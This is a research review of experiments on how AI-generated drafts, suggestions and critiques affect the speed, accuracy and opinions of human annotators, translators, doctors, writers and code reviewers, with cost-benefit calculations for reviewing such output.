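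Weisz and colleagues left two engineers out of the comparison between working with and without drafts. Both knew how to program but had forgotten much of their Python. Without a draft, one gave up after 17 minutes with nothing written, and the other after 13 minutes with only five lines. Both later improved the drafts they received. They are the clearest cases of people who could repair a program they couldn't have written. Leaving them out makes the average benefit of drafts look smaller than it was.

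An earlier study, *Perfection Not Required?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2021), asked 11 engineers whether they would want such a flawed tool. Many said yes, as long as the errors were not too numerous or distracting. One would accept "a head start of any sort" but would rather do the work alone if the draft was "egregiously wrong". The engineers also tried a display that highlighted the parts of a draft where the model was unsure and offered alternatives for some of them. Two found a real error in a loop by comparing the alternatives. Showing alternatives only where the drafts differ might therefore avoid the burden of five complete versions, though neither study tested whether this reduces errors.

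TransCoder is much weaker than current coding models, so its error rates don't represent theirs. The experiment still shows how much a bad draft can help someone who is short of time or out of practice. Other early experiments that Weisz and colleagues review had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that programmers using generated drafts documented their code faster and just as well. Xu and colleagues found no clear gain in speed or correctness from a model that turned plain-language requests into code. Clark and colleagues found that people wrote less creative slogans with a model's help.

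### Suggested questions for a reading test

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) studied annotators who wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages to train a model, and highlighted each answer in the text. An assistant could suggest a question for the highlighted answer, and the annotator could use it, edit it, ignore it or ask for another.

Bartolo and colleagues compared 20 settings and collected 2,000 questions in each. They randomly assigned online workers to the settings and had other workers check that the questions were valid. They measured how long people took and how often a strong question-answering model got a valid question wrong. Questions that a model gets wrong are useful because they show what it has yet to learn, but they are rare, and writing them is expensive.

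The table covers the settings without a bonus for fooling the model, and adds one in which people had the bonus but no suggestions.

| Help | Median time per question | Valid questions that fooled the model | Time per such question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 seconds | 0.63% | 3.2 hours |
| Likeliest suggestions first | 37.5 seconds | 0.62% | 2.4 hours |
| Suggestions the model failed on first | 55.6 seconds | 4.02% | 29 minutes |
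| Suggestions the model was unsure about first | 63.1 seconds | 2.77% | 50 minutes |
| None, with a bonus for fooling the model | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% | 81 minutes |

The most likely suggestions cut annotation time by a third and didn't change how often the questions fooled the model. Suggestions that the model had failed on saved almost no time but produced six times as many model-fooling questions. Bartolo and colleagues expected these suggestions to be worse on average. A model may fail on a question because the question is hard, makes no sense, or doesn't fit the highlighted answer. A person can tell these cases apart and can sometimes turn a bad question into a good hard one. Suggestions chosen because they were probably right would have included few of these questions.

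Collecting more questions that fooled a model did not necessarily produce better training data. Bartolo and colleagues trained a new model on each set of 2,000 questions and tested it on 12 varied collections. It averaged 52.0 out of 100 with questions written without help, and 54.3 with questions written with help from suggestions that the original model had failed on. It averaged 58.8 with questions from people who had no suggestions but earned a bonus for fooling the original model, although fewer than half as many of these questions fooled it as in the set written with suggestions. Trying to outwit a model may lead people to write more varied questions even when they fail.

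The other 15 settings combined suggestions with the bonus. In some, the assistant suggested the answer as well as the question. The fastest of these took 38.5 seconds per question and fooled the model 5.63% of the time, beating the unaided bonus setting on both measures. Models trained on its questions also did better on a hard test that people had written to fool an earlier model (40.3 against 34.2). But on the 12 varied collections, all 15 settings scored below the unaided bonus setting's 58.8. The gap mostly disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues mixed in 2,000 older questions. The assistant in the fastest setting had learned from questions like those in the hard test, so its suggestions may have steered people towards that style.

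Bartolo and colleagues report how often people asked for suggestions but not how often they accepted them. People made an average of 0.67 to 0.91 requests per question, depending on the type of assistant. At the lowest rate, they must have written at least a third of the questions without asking for help. They asked more often when the assistant favored difficult suggestions, perhaps because they rejected more of those suggestions. A high request rate can therefore mean that people find the suggestions useful or that they have to keep asking for better ones.

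### Starting text that saved no time

Prefilling a text box doesn't always make writing faster. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had professional annotators read a sentence and write three more: one that must be true if the first is true, one that must be false, and one that could be either. Such examples are used to train models to identify what follows from a text.

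In the ordinary version, the three boxes were empty. In a second version, each contained a copy of the original sentence, and in a third, each contained a similar sentence from Wikipedia. The annotators could edit or delete this text, which came from copying or searching rather than from a model's attempt at an answer.

All three versions took three to four minutes per original sentence. The starting text saved typing, but people still had to decide what to change so that the new sentence had the right relation to the original. Bartolo and colleagues' assistant, by contrast, offered complete questions that a writer could sometimes use without changes.

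Bowman and colleagues then used 8,500 examples from each version to train a model before it learned eight other language tasks. The model averaged 72.2 points with the ordinary examples, 69.6 with edited copies and 70.3 with edited Wikipedia sentences. The order was the same for a second model, but the differences were smaller. The ordinary examples scored highest even though many annotators worked on the other versions later, after getting more feedback.

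The starting text did remove some unwanted clues. People who write false sentences from scratch often use "never", so a model can predict the label without the original sentence. In a test of this, a model correctly predicted 57.9% of the labels for examples written from scratch, 40.4% for edited copies of the original sentence, and 45.1% for edited Wikipedia sentences. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Bowman and colleagues suggest that empty boxes encourage creativity that is good for training data, and that edited text may suit test data better.

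### Do better machine translations save more time?

Professional translators often correct a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch, a practice called post-editing. Researchers usually measure the quality of the machine's translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation.

Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, describe a 2016 experiment by Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, who made nine deliberately weakened versions of an older kind of translation system, with BLEU scores from about 25 to 30. Each extra BLEU point saved translators 0.16 seconds per word, or 3–4% of their time. At that rate, going from the worst version to the best would save about 15 minutes per thousand words.

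Zouhar and colleagues found no such steady gain with newer systems. They gave 15 professionals 99 passages to translate into Czech, including news, a lease and technical documentation. The starting translations came from 13 systems with BLEU scores from 25 to 38. Some documents instead came with a human translation or only the English text.

| Starting point | BLEU | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
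| Human translation | – | 3.2 |
| Google's system | 37.6 | 4.5 |
| Weakest system | 25.4 | 5.1 |
| English text only | – | 6.0 |
| System that translates whole documents | 37.4 | 8.0 |

Translators made fewer changes to the output of better machine translation systems, but the time they took had no clear relation to BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality. Post-editing was slower than translating from scratch with six of the 13 systems, though overall the two didn't differ significantly in speed. Each extra BLEU point was associated with 0.04 more seconds per word across all the systems, but 0.51 fewer seconds per word among the best eight. Zouhar and colleagues read these opposite results as a sign of uncertainty, and advise companies not to expect much from small improvements in automatic scores.

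The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Only one translator worked on each combination of document and system, so a slow translator could make a good system look bad. The software also counted interruptions as thinking time, in one case recording 1,482 seconds for a single word, so Zouhar and colleagues capped thinking time at ten seconds per word.

A second group of 17 professionals reviewed the finished translations. Again, the starting system's BLEU score had no significant relation to the severity of the remaining errors. Editing the whole-document system's output reduced its average error severity per sentence from 0.83 to 0.28, the lowest of all. Translations made from the English text alone scored 0.61. The translators who edited that system's output had also been among the slowest, so they may have been more careful.

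Other language pairs show larger savings. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) found that post-editing took 63% less time and 59% fewer keystrokes than translating from scratch, with similar quality. Automatic scores also correlated moderately to strongly with effort, unlike in the Czech experiment.

Part of the disagreement may come from the scores. BLEU compares a draft with an independent translation, so it can penalize good wording that a post-editor would keep. Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, found that the best indicator of effort was how much a draft differed from its own corrected version, followed by people's direct ratings, with comparisons to independent translations the worst. A project can measure how much a draft changes only after someone has edited it, so it needs a trial with real translators before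 it chooses a system.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), a larger experiment with language models, did find that better models help. In it, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 models. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. This is compatible with Zouhar and colleagues' advice, since a tenfold increase in computing power is a much bigger step than the difference between several good systems.

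### Drafts of answers to patients

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye doctors in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, a second could edit a draft from the language model GPT-4o, and a third could tell the model what to change.

| | Average time | Drafts changed | Harmful ratings among 144 answers |
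|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52 seconds | – | 14 |
| Editing the draft | 28 seconds | 24% | 7 |
| Instructing the model | 46 seconds | 35% | 5 |

The time savings came from drafts that doctors left unchanged, which must have taken about 21 seconds each. When doctors edited a draft themselves, they took about 50 seconds, almost the same as writing from scratch. If these times held, even a much weaker model would seldom have slowed the doctors down, because they could fix its drafts as quickly as they could write their own. But when doctors instructed the model to change a draft, they took 85 seconds, partly because they often needed several attempts.

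Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated those based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. But the answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, against 335 for edited drafts. One only told a patient who had asked about blood pressure medicine to follow the doctor's instructions. The raters also never saw the unedited drafts as a separate group, so we can't tell how much editing improved them.

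The doctors did catch some real mistakes, including a false assurance to patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery and a recommendation to fast for six hours when two are enough under local anesthetic. But they kept other advice even when they disagreed with it. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their head but kept the draft's one week because it was "not completely wrong". The 76% acceptance rate therefore overstates how often the doctors would have given the same answer themselves, though a hospital might welcome the more uniform advice.

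Doctors seem to change AI drafts much more when answering real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in hospital pilots seldom used AI drafts, nearly always had to edit them before sending, and did not consistently save time. A reply to a patient has to fit that person's history, whereas Sharma and colleagues used general questions.

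### When the draft is better than the expert

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, suggests that editing AI answers can stop helping as models improve. It grades answers in 5,000 realistic medical conversations against criteria that 262 doctors helped to write. OpenAI also had doctors write answers, either alone or by improving answers from its models.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors who edited answers from the September 2024 models improved them, while doctors writing alone scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 outperformed the doctors. DHInsights likewise reports that the doctors' answers were no longer significantly better than those of the newer models. In less than a year, the drafts had become good enough that doctors could not reliably improve them, at least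 by this measure.

The measure may favor the models. Doctors don't normally write long chat replies, and an answer that covers more of the criteria scores higher even if a patient would prefer a short one. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and was also one of the models compared, though it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. A doctor who knows the patient might notice a problem that the criteria don't cover.

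*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that doctors scored 43.7 on a harder test from 2026, even with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in a product designed for clinicians. OpenAI built this test too, and gave extra weight to difficult conversations. The scores compare models with doctors who wrote their own answers, so they don't show what doctors could add to a model's draft.

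With a weak model, the main question is whether a draft helps the person. With a strong one, it is whether the person still helps the draft. Suppose a share *s* of drafts are sound, and reviewers repair a share *r* of the faulty ones but spoil a share *o* of the sound ones. Reviewing then leaves more sound drafts than accepting everything only if *s* is below

*r* / (*r* + *o*).

If reviewers repair half of the faulty drafts and spoil 5% of the sound ones, review increases the number of sound drafts only when fewer than about 91% are sound to begin with. With 80 sound drafts out of 100, reviewers repair 10 and spoil 4. With 95 sound drafts, they repair 2 or 3 and spoil about 5. This calculation counts every fault equally. If the faults they repair are dangerous and the ones they introduce are minor, review is still worthwhile when well over 91% of the drafts are sound.

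Reviewers may also fix a smaller share of the remaining errors as drafts improve. Zouhar and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that very fluent translations can be harder to correct, because the mistakes no longer stand out as bad writing.

So a better model may not improve the finished work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which shares its main title with Merali's translation paper, covers consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Models trained with more computing power produced significantly better work on their own, but people who used them did not. The estimated effect on people's work was close to zero, though a modest gain or loss is possible. Projects that adopt a stronger model should therefore score some of its drafts before anyone edits them.

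## Suggestions that are seen but not chosen

Suppose a tool suggests "cisplatin" for "carbo" in a medical note. The annotator knows this is wrong, but seeing the name of a related cancer drug reminds them of carboplatin, so they label the term sooner than they would have alone. The tool's log records only that they rejected the suggestion, even though it helped them.

The effect of an unchosen suggestion is the difference between what a person produces after rejecting it and what they would have produced on the same item without seeing it. Their work may be better, worse, slower or just worded differently.

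### What a rejected suggestion can do

Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022), in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, recorded such effects as they happened. Fourteen amateur writers in India each wrote two movie reviews while thinking aloud, the second with phrase suggestions from GPT-2, an early language model. Bhat and colleagues had trained one version of the model on favorable reviews and another on unfavorable ones. After the writing sessions, the researchers went through the recordings with the writers and often asked them what they had been about to write when a suggestion appeared.

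- **Reminding.** The model suggested that "the writing is also pretty good". The writer disagreed, but realized that the review could cover the writing, and called it weird.
- **Ruling out.** A suggestion that the movie was not funny made another writer think about how it was a drama and not a comedy. Someone who can reject an option already knows enough to rule it out, but may not have thought of doing so.
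- **Imitation.** After seeing "great acting, good storyline and a great cast", a writer produced a list of the same form about other features of the movie.
- **Provoking a correction.** A writer who had called a movie "okay-ish" kept getting praise for it as suggestions, and responded with "this movie is not good", a harsher verdict than the one they had started with.
- **Distraction.** One writer was forming a sentence, looked up at the screen and lost track of it.

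Writers who already had a sentence in mind were less affected by suggestions than those who didn't know what to write next. If annotators respond the same way, rejected suggestions should affect them most on items where they are stuck.

Each of these cases isolates one unchosen suggestion, but it depends on the writer's account of what they would have written without it. Bhat and colleagues didn't score the reviews for quality. Sentences written with suggestions tended to be shorter and simpler, such as "The acting was flat and the writing was terrible", but unchosen suggestions may not explain the difference, because those reviews also contained accepted phrases, were always written second and were about a different movie.

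### Why usage logs can't settle it

Logs record which suggestions people rejected and what they then produced. But people tend to choose none of the suggestions when the model is wrong, and the model tends to be wrong on hard items. Their work on these items would probably be worse than average even if the suggestions had no effect.

Randomly showing or hiding suggestions solves only part of the problem. In an invented example, annotators label 100 items with suggestions shown. They accept a suggestion on 60 items and get 54 of those right, and they get 20 of the other 40 right, for a total of 74. On 100 similar items with suggestions hidden, annotators get 70 right. Showing suggestions therefore adds four right answers, but two very different explanations fit these totals.

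| | 60 items where people accept a suggestion | 40 items where they accept nothing | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 54 right | 20 right | 74 right |
| Hidden, if only accepted suggestions help | 50 right | 20 right | 70 right |
| Hidden, if only unchosen suggestions help | 54 right | 16 right | 70 right |

When suggestions are hidden, nobody knows which 60 items people would have accepted them on, so the experimenter sees only the total of 70.

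One solution is to run the experiment in two rounds. The first round identifies items for which almost no annotator accepts a suggestion. In the second, new annotators see the suggestions for a random half of those items. Nearly all of the difference between the halves must then come from unchosen suggestions.

Another option is to display suggestions that people can't insert. People then save no typing, but they still spend time reading the suggestions and can get ideas from them. They can still copy a suggestion by hand, so the experimenter has to check for that.

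For written work, a third design uses two different suggestions for each item, showing one at random and hiding the other. If seeing a suggestion has no influence, the finished text should on average resemble both equally. The hidden suggestion is needed because models often predict what people would have written anyway. When Bhat and colleagues ran their models on reviews written without suggestions, an average of about 0.3 words of each predicted phrase matched what the person wrote next.

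This third test works better when writers can see the suggestion but can't insert it. Applying the test only to texts whose writers rejected the suggestion would be a mistake. People accept suggestions that are close to what they want to say, so the rejected ones would look unusually different from the finished text.

### Translators who typed almost everything

In *Interactive Assistance to Human Translators using Statistical Machine Translation Methods*, Koehn and Haddow (2009) asked ten university students and staff to translate French news into English. Each translated five blocks of about 40 sentences, one of them without help. For another block, the tool displayed several possible translations of each word and phrase, which translators could click to insert. For a third, it predicted the next words, which they could accept by pressing a key. They had both kinds of help for a fourth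 block, and for a fifth they corrected a full machine translation.

Some translators hardly used the options or predictions. In five cases, they typed at least 93% of the characters in their translations themselves. The table compares their results in those cases with their unaided work.

| Translator and help | Typed by hand | Sentences judged correct, without → with help | Seconds per word, without → with help |
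|---|---|---|---|
| A, phrase options | 99% | 38% → 59% | 2.8 → 2.9 |
| B, phrase options | 93% | 49% → 51% | 3.4 → 4.3 |
| B, predictions | 100% | 49% → 53% | 3.4 → 3.8 |
| C, predictions | 100% | 64% → 61% | 3.2 → 6.0 |
| D, both | 100% | 68% → 66% | 2.8 → 3.0 |

Translator A's result is weak evidence that unused options can greatly improve a translation. The gain amounts to about eight more correct sentences out of 40, in a different text. The experiment allows 40 such comparisons between aided and unaided work, so one gap of this size could easily be chance. The judges also saw all ten translations of a sentence together, and Koehn and Haddow suspected that the judges marked about half as correct regardless of quality. In the other four cases, the share of correct sentences changed by four points or less.

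In all five cases, the translator worked more slowly than when unaided, though some of this is due to the texts. A and B had phrase options for a block that took the ten translators an average of 3.9 seconds per word, while the block they translated unaided took 3.1. This difference between the blocks would explain nearly all of B's slowdown with options, but it doesn't explain C's, since C's two blocks took similar times on average. C accepted none of the predictions, but paused more and typed for longer when they were on the screen.

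The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the effect of unchosen suggestions, because a translator can read an option and type it by hand, and the log then records it as typed. Translator A may have used many of the options without clicking on them.

### The cost of reading while typing

The time that suggestions take up is easier to study in ordinary typing. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), 156 people each wrote four short emails, with zero, one, three or six suggestions of up to four words appearing whenever they paused.

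| Suggestions in the list | Average time per email | Lists from which people kept a suggestion | Average time to choose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 seconds | – | – |
| 1 | 188 seconds | 10% | 2.4 seconds |
| 3 | 209 seconds | 15% | 4.0 seconds |
| 6 | 247 seconds | 19% | 5.5 seconds |

People took significantly longer per email with six suggestions than with one or none. No other differences in time per email were significant. Each suggestion after the first added about 0.6 seconds to the time people needed to choose one.

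A rough calculation suggests that people save time only if they reject unwanted suggestions very quickly. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs six seconds to type four words. When one suggestion is shown, choosing it takes 2.4 seconds, which saves 3.6. But at a 10% acceptance rate, people dismiss nine suggestions for every one they accept, so each dismissal must take less than 0.4 seconds for them to save time. When six suggestions are shown, accepting one saves only half a second, and people dismiss about four lists for each one they use. Each dismissal would then have to take less than about 0.12 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read anything.

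People can avoid this drawback by not looking at the suggestions. Buschek and colleagues point out that people may have dismissed a list without reading it, because continuing to type was enough to dismiss it. Eye tracking could separate suggestions that people saw and rejected from those they ignored. Annotation logs have the same limitation, since they can show that a suggestion was on the screen but not that anyone read it.

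Whether suggestions slow people down also seems to depend on the writer. Native English speakers averaged 148 seconds per email with one suggestion and 140 without any, while non-native speakers averaged 215 with one and 234 without. These differences could be due to chance, but they make sense if a suggested phrase is more useful to someone who would otherwise have to search for it.

Buschek and colleagues also cite a study of smartphone typing in which using word prediction was correlated with slower typing, though slow typists may have more reason to use it. Designers of typing tools have long kept suggestions short for fear that reading them would take longer than typing the words. One remedy is to show a suggestion only when it is likely to save enough time to justify the interruption.

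The suggestions also changed what people wrote. Phrases from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common in birthday emails written with suggestions, while phrases such as "have a lovely day" were 14 times as common in those written without them. Nobody rated the emails, so we can't tell whether the change improved them. The counts also include accepted phrases, and people accepted at least one suggestion in 88% of the emails written with suggestions.

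Buschek and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment by Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos in which text suggestions made image captions more predictable. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, suggestions with a positive slant led to more positive reviews. Both results are about finished texts, which can include suggested words that people accepted. Predictable wording does more harm in a dataset of captions than in a birthday email, because it could mean that details are missing or that a model trained on the captions learns another model's habits.

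### When the accepted messages are taken out

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tried to separate the effects of using suggestions from the effects of seeing them. In their first experiment, 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue by text message. The software randomly gave or denied each person access to Google's "smart replies", which are short ready-made answers. About 14% of messages were smart replies.

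People with access to smart replies sent 10% more messages per minute, and their messages were slightly more positive in tone, by 0.026 on the scale used. When Hohenstein and colleagues left out the smart replies and scored only the messages people had typed, the difference was 0.019 and no longer significant. They concluded that displaying the replies had not in itself affected tone. But 0.019 is nearly three quarters of 0.026, so most of the effect may have remained.

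The second experiment is more convincing. Another 291 pairs were offered positive smart replies, negative ones, Google's usual ones or none. Conversations were more negative when negative replies were available than when positive ones were. Excluding the smart replies that people sent, there was almost no difference in tone between the four groups (p = 0.78).

This comes close to isolating the effect of unchosen suggestions, but removing messages can distort the comparison. If people used the negative replies where they would have typed something negative anyway, the remaining messages would be unusually positive, which could hide a small effect of seeing the suggestions. Suggestions might also change more than tone, and the experiment doesn't show whether the replies gave people ideas for arguments or improved the conversations.

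### Opinions that shift without an accepted word

Longer suggestions contain arguments as well as tone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

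People who worked with a model were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the model's side in a given sentence. In a later survey, 45% of those who had worked with the model that favored social media said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

Accepted suggestions seem to account for most of the shift in the posts, even though participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting anything. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the average sentence moved by 0.29 towards the model's side. Participants accepted 11.5% of sentences whole and wrote about another 25% jointly with the model. If these sentences were as one-sided as the suggestions shown, and replaced sentences with the control group's average opinion, they would account for roughly 0.20 to 0.25 of the 0.29. They would account for less if participants mostly accepted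 suggestions that they already agreed with.

About one person in four accepted no suggestions at all, but Jakesch and colleagues give no separate result for them.

Several of the same researchers studied this group in a later paper led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words that favored testing, some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group had no help. People who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the control group, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Attitudes also shifted among the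 roughly 30% who accepted no suggested words.

Participants chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group from the start. But in the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the AI's position accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably began further from the AI's position than average, which would make the shift look smaller than it was. The shift in this group is better evidence that unchosen suggestions have an effect than the results of the earlier experiment.

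The fixed list, which people couldn't insert text from, had a weaker effect than the interactive suggestions. But the list also appeared before people started writing, while the interactive suggestions appeared as they wrote, so either timing or the ability to insert text could explain the difference.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their views weeks before they wrote about one of four topics, such as the death penalty. Those who received slanted suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group did not. Dolan reports that warning people about the slant in advance didn't reduce the shift. An annotation project therefore shouldn't assume that telling annotators about a model's bias will protect their judgment.

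Both experiments measured attitudes, which have no right answer, so they can't show that unchosen suggestions make work better or worse. The suggestions were also deliberately one-sided. Ordinary errors in many directions might largely cancel out over a dataset, but a consistent slant would not.

The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which participants evaluated two job candidates from memory, with suggested phrases that stressed one candidate's competence or warmth. Participants accepted suggestions at high rates, so their evaluations can't show what effect the few rejected phrases had.

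### What this means for annotation

There is little direct evidence from annotation. The closest to a clean test comes from Levy and colleagues' study, in which clinicians saw only wrong labels for some terms. On those terms, they were about as fast and as accurate as clinicians without a shortlist. This suggests that rejected labels neither helped nor hurt much, but the groups were so small that a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

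Rejected suggestions may also have influenced annotators in other experiments, but those experiments don't isolate the effect. In Bartolo and colleagues' study, question writers could have taken an idea from a difficult suggestion they rejected, but the results don't separate questions written this way from those they edited or wrote without asking for help.

Rejected suggestions could also influence how people judge later items. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 67% of the time. The paper reports that working with the AI increased people's own bias. They answered each item before seeing the AI's answer to it, so a drift in their first answers would have to come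 from earlier items. But the drift could be due to the AI answers they had adopted, the ones they had rejected, or both.

A labeling project could test this with the two-round design, but it would need many judgments because the effect is probably small. If people get about half of these hard items right, having the usual 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points would take roughly 1,600 judgments with suggestions shown and 1,600 with them hidden. That assumes the judgments are independent, so a project with only a few annotators would need more. The test should also record time, since rejected suggestions can slow people down even when they don't affect accuracy.

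## Model-written critiques that are partly wrong

Developers who train a model on human feedback need raters who can tell good answers from bad ones. If raters overlook a flaw, training can reward the model for answers that contain it. One remedy is to have another model list possible flaws in each answer for the rater to check. The list may reveal flaws the rater would have missed, but some of the listed flaws will be imaginary. Checking these takes time, and a rater who believes one will give a good answer a lower score.

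*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a critique that mixes a useful point with a poor one. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir", but its code just checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". A critic model flagged that a folder with a similar name would also pass this check, which is a real security hole. It also flagged that the function could only read files, although nobody had asked for a function that could write to them.

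### Flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list every flaw they could find in short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story. Some people worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a model, sorted by the model's predictions of their helpfulness. Those who saw critiques could add one to their own list with a click and then edit it.

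Some summaries came from the model and others from people writing honestly. The same people also wrote misleading summaries with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. In one, soldiers came for a girl's mother, when in the original text they came for her father.

People reported about 50% more flaws when they saw the model's critiques. The table covers the misleading summaries. The people who wrote them judged which reported flaws were valid. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

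| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| People who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| False flaws reported per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The share of reported flaws that were valid hardly changed, so people were not accepting whatever the model proposed. But they reported more flaws overall, with about one extra false flaw for every two extra valid ones. More than half of the people still missed the planted flaw.

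People found many more flaws with the model's critiques than without them, even though they used only roughly one critique per summary. They edited only 15% of the critiques they used. Judging the critiques by their low acceptance rate could therefore understate how much they helped.

Even a wrong critique can point to a real flaw. One summary in the paper's published samples misspells "principles" as "principals". Three of the model's critiques gave the right spelling, while the other two proposed adding an "l" or an "a". Someone who read only those two would still have looked at the misspelled word.

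When people rated the model's own summaries, critiques lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower ratings may be more accurate, but Saunders and colleagues had no reference ratings to compare them with. Most of the additional flaws people found with the critiques were minor, but some were more serious.

### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. They tested it on bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's code and on ChatGPT's own mistakes that a rater had already noticed. The contractors were asked to choose bugs that a critic model missed at least once in three attempts.

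The natural bugs were easier to find and less severe, as we might expect of bugs that someone had already caught. Neither set represents the natural bugs that raters overlook, which are the ones they most need help with.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, and also because they didn't know some of the software libraries and some of the bugs were very subtle.

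In a third arrangement, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each review, judged the results. On natural bugs, the three arrangements compared as follows:

| Who wrote the review | Coverage of serious problems | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
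| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person starting from CriticGPT's comments | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

People working with CriticGPT therefore caught more problems than people working alone, and they removed some of its false claims. They didn't catch more than CriticGPT did by itself, and they deleted its comments more often than they added their own. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study gained nothing from ChatGPT's reviews, which caught fewer problems than people did alone. A critic that finds more problems than the reviewer can improve the review even if the reviewer stops searching.

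CriticGPT's results are now dated. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code, which lets it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Developers still have to choose how many doubtful problems it should report.

### How many false critiques are worth reading?

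McAleese and colleagues found that longer reviews were more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include an invented or trivial one. To control this tradeoff, they searched through 28 candidate reviews of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest sum of a predicted quality score and a bonus for each comment. Raising the bonus selected longer reviews, which covered more real problems but contained more false claims. They didn't know which bonus would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant collecting data and training a model at each setting.

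Suppose a critic lists ten flaws, of which three are real, and each takes two minutes to check. A rater who checks them all spends 20 minutes, or 6 minutes 40 seconds per real flaw. At $30 an hour, that time costs $3.33, so checking the list is worthwhile if finding a real flaw is worth more than that.

If the rater would have found one of the three real flaws anyway, the list adds only two, so reading it is worthwhile only if finding each flaw is worth at least 10 minutes of work, or $5. Suppose the rater also believes one of the seven false critiques, and that this does as much harm as finding a real flaw does good. The net gain is then one flaw for 20 minutes of work, so finding a flaw has to be worth at least $10. If the rater believes two false critiques, the net gain is zero, and the list is not worth reading however valuable a flaw is.

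If the critiques are ranked well, a shorter list can be worth checking even when the full list is not. If two of the three real flaws are among the first four critiques, finding them takes the rater four minutes per flaw. Finding the third takes another 12 minutes because the rater has to check six more critiques.

Saunders and colleagues compared lists of different lengths in an earlier test:

| Critiques shown | Average time per summary | Flaws reported per summary |
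|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 minutes | 0.74 |
| 4 | 5.8 minutes | 1.06 |
| 8 | 6.3 minutes | 1.31 |

With eight critiques instead of four, people spent about 0.4 minutes longer and reported about 0.25 more flaws, or less than two minutes per additional flaw. They spent no longer with eight critiques than with none, perhaps because reading the list replaced some of their own searching. The time differences are within the margin of error, though, and the table includes every flaw people reported, valid or not.

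Trębacz and colleagues use a similar calculation for code review. The expected benefit of showing a comment is

*pV* − *t* − (1 − *p*)*F*,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *V* the value of a correct one, *t* the cost of checking it, and *F* the damage done by a false alarm. With *p* at 30%, *t* at two minutes and no further damage from false alarms, this gives the same 6 minutes 40 seconds as before. If each false alarm does another minute's worth of damage on average, a correct comment has to be worth nine minutes.

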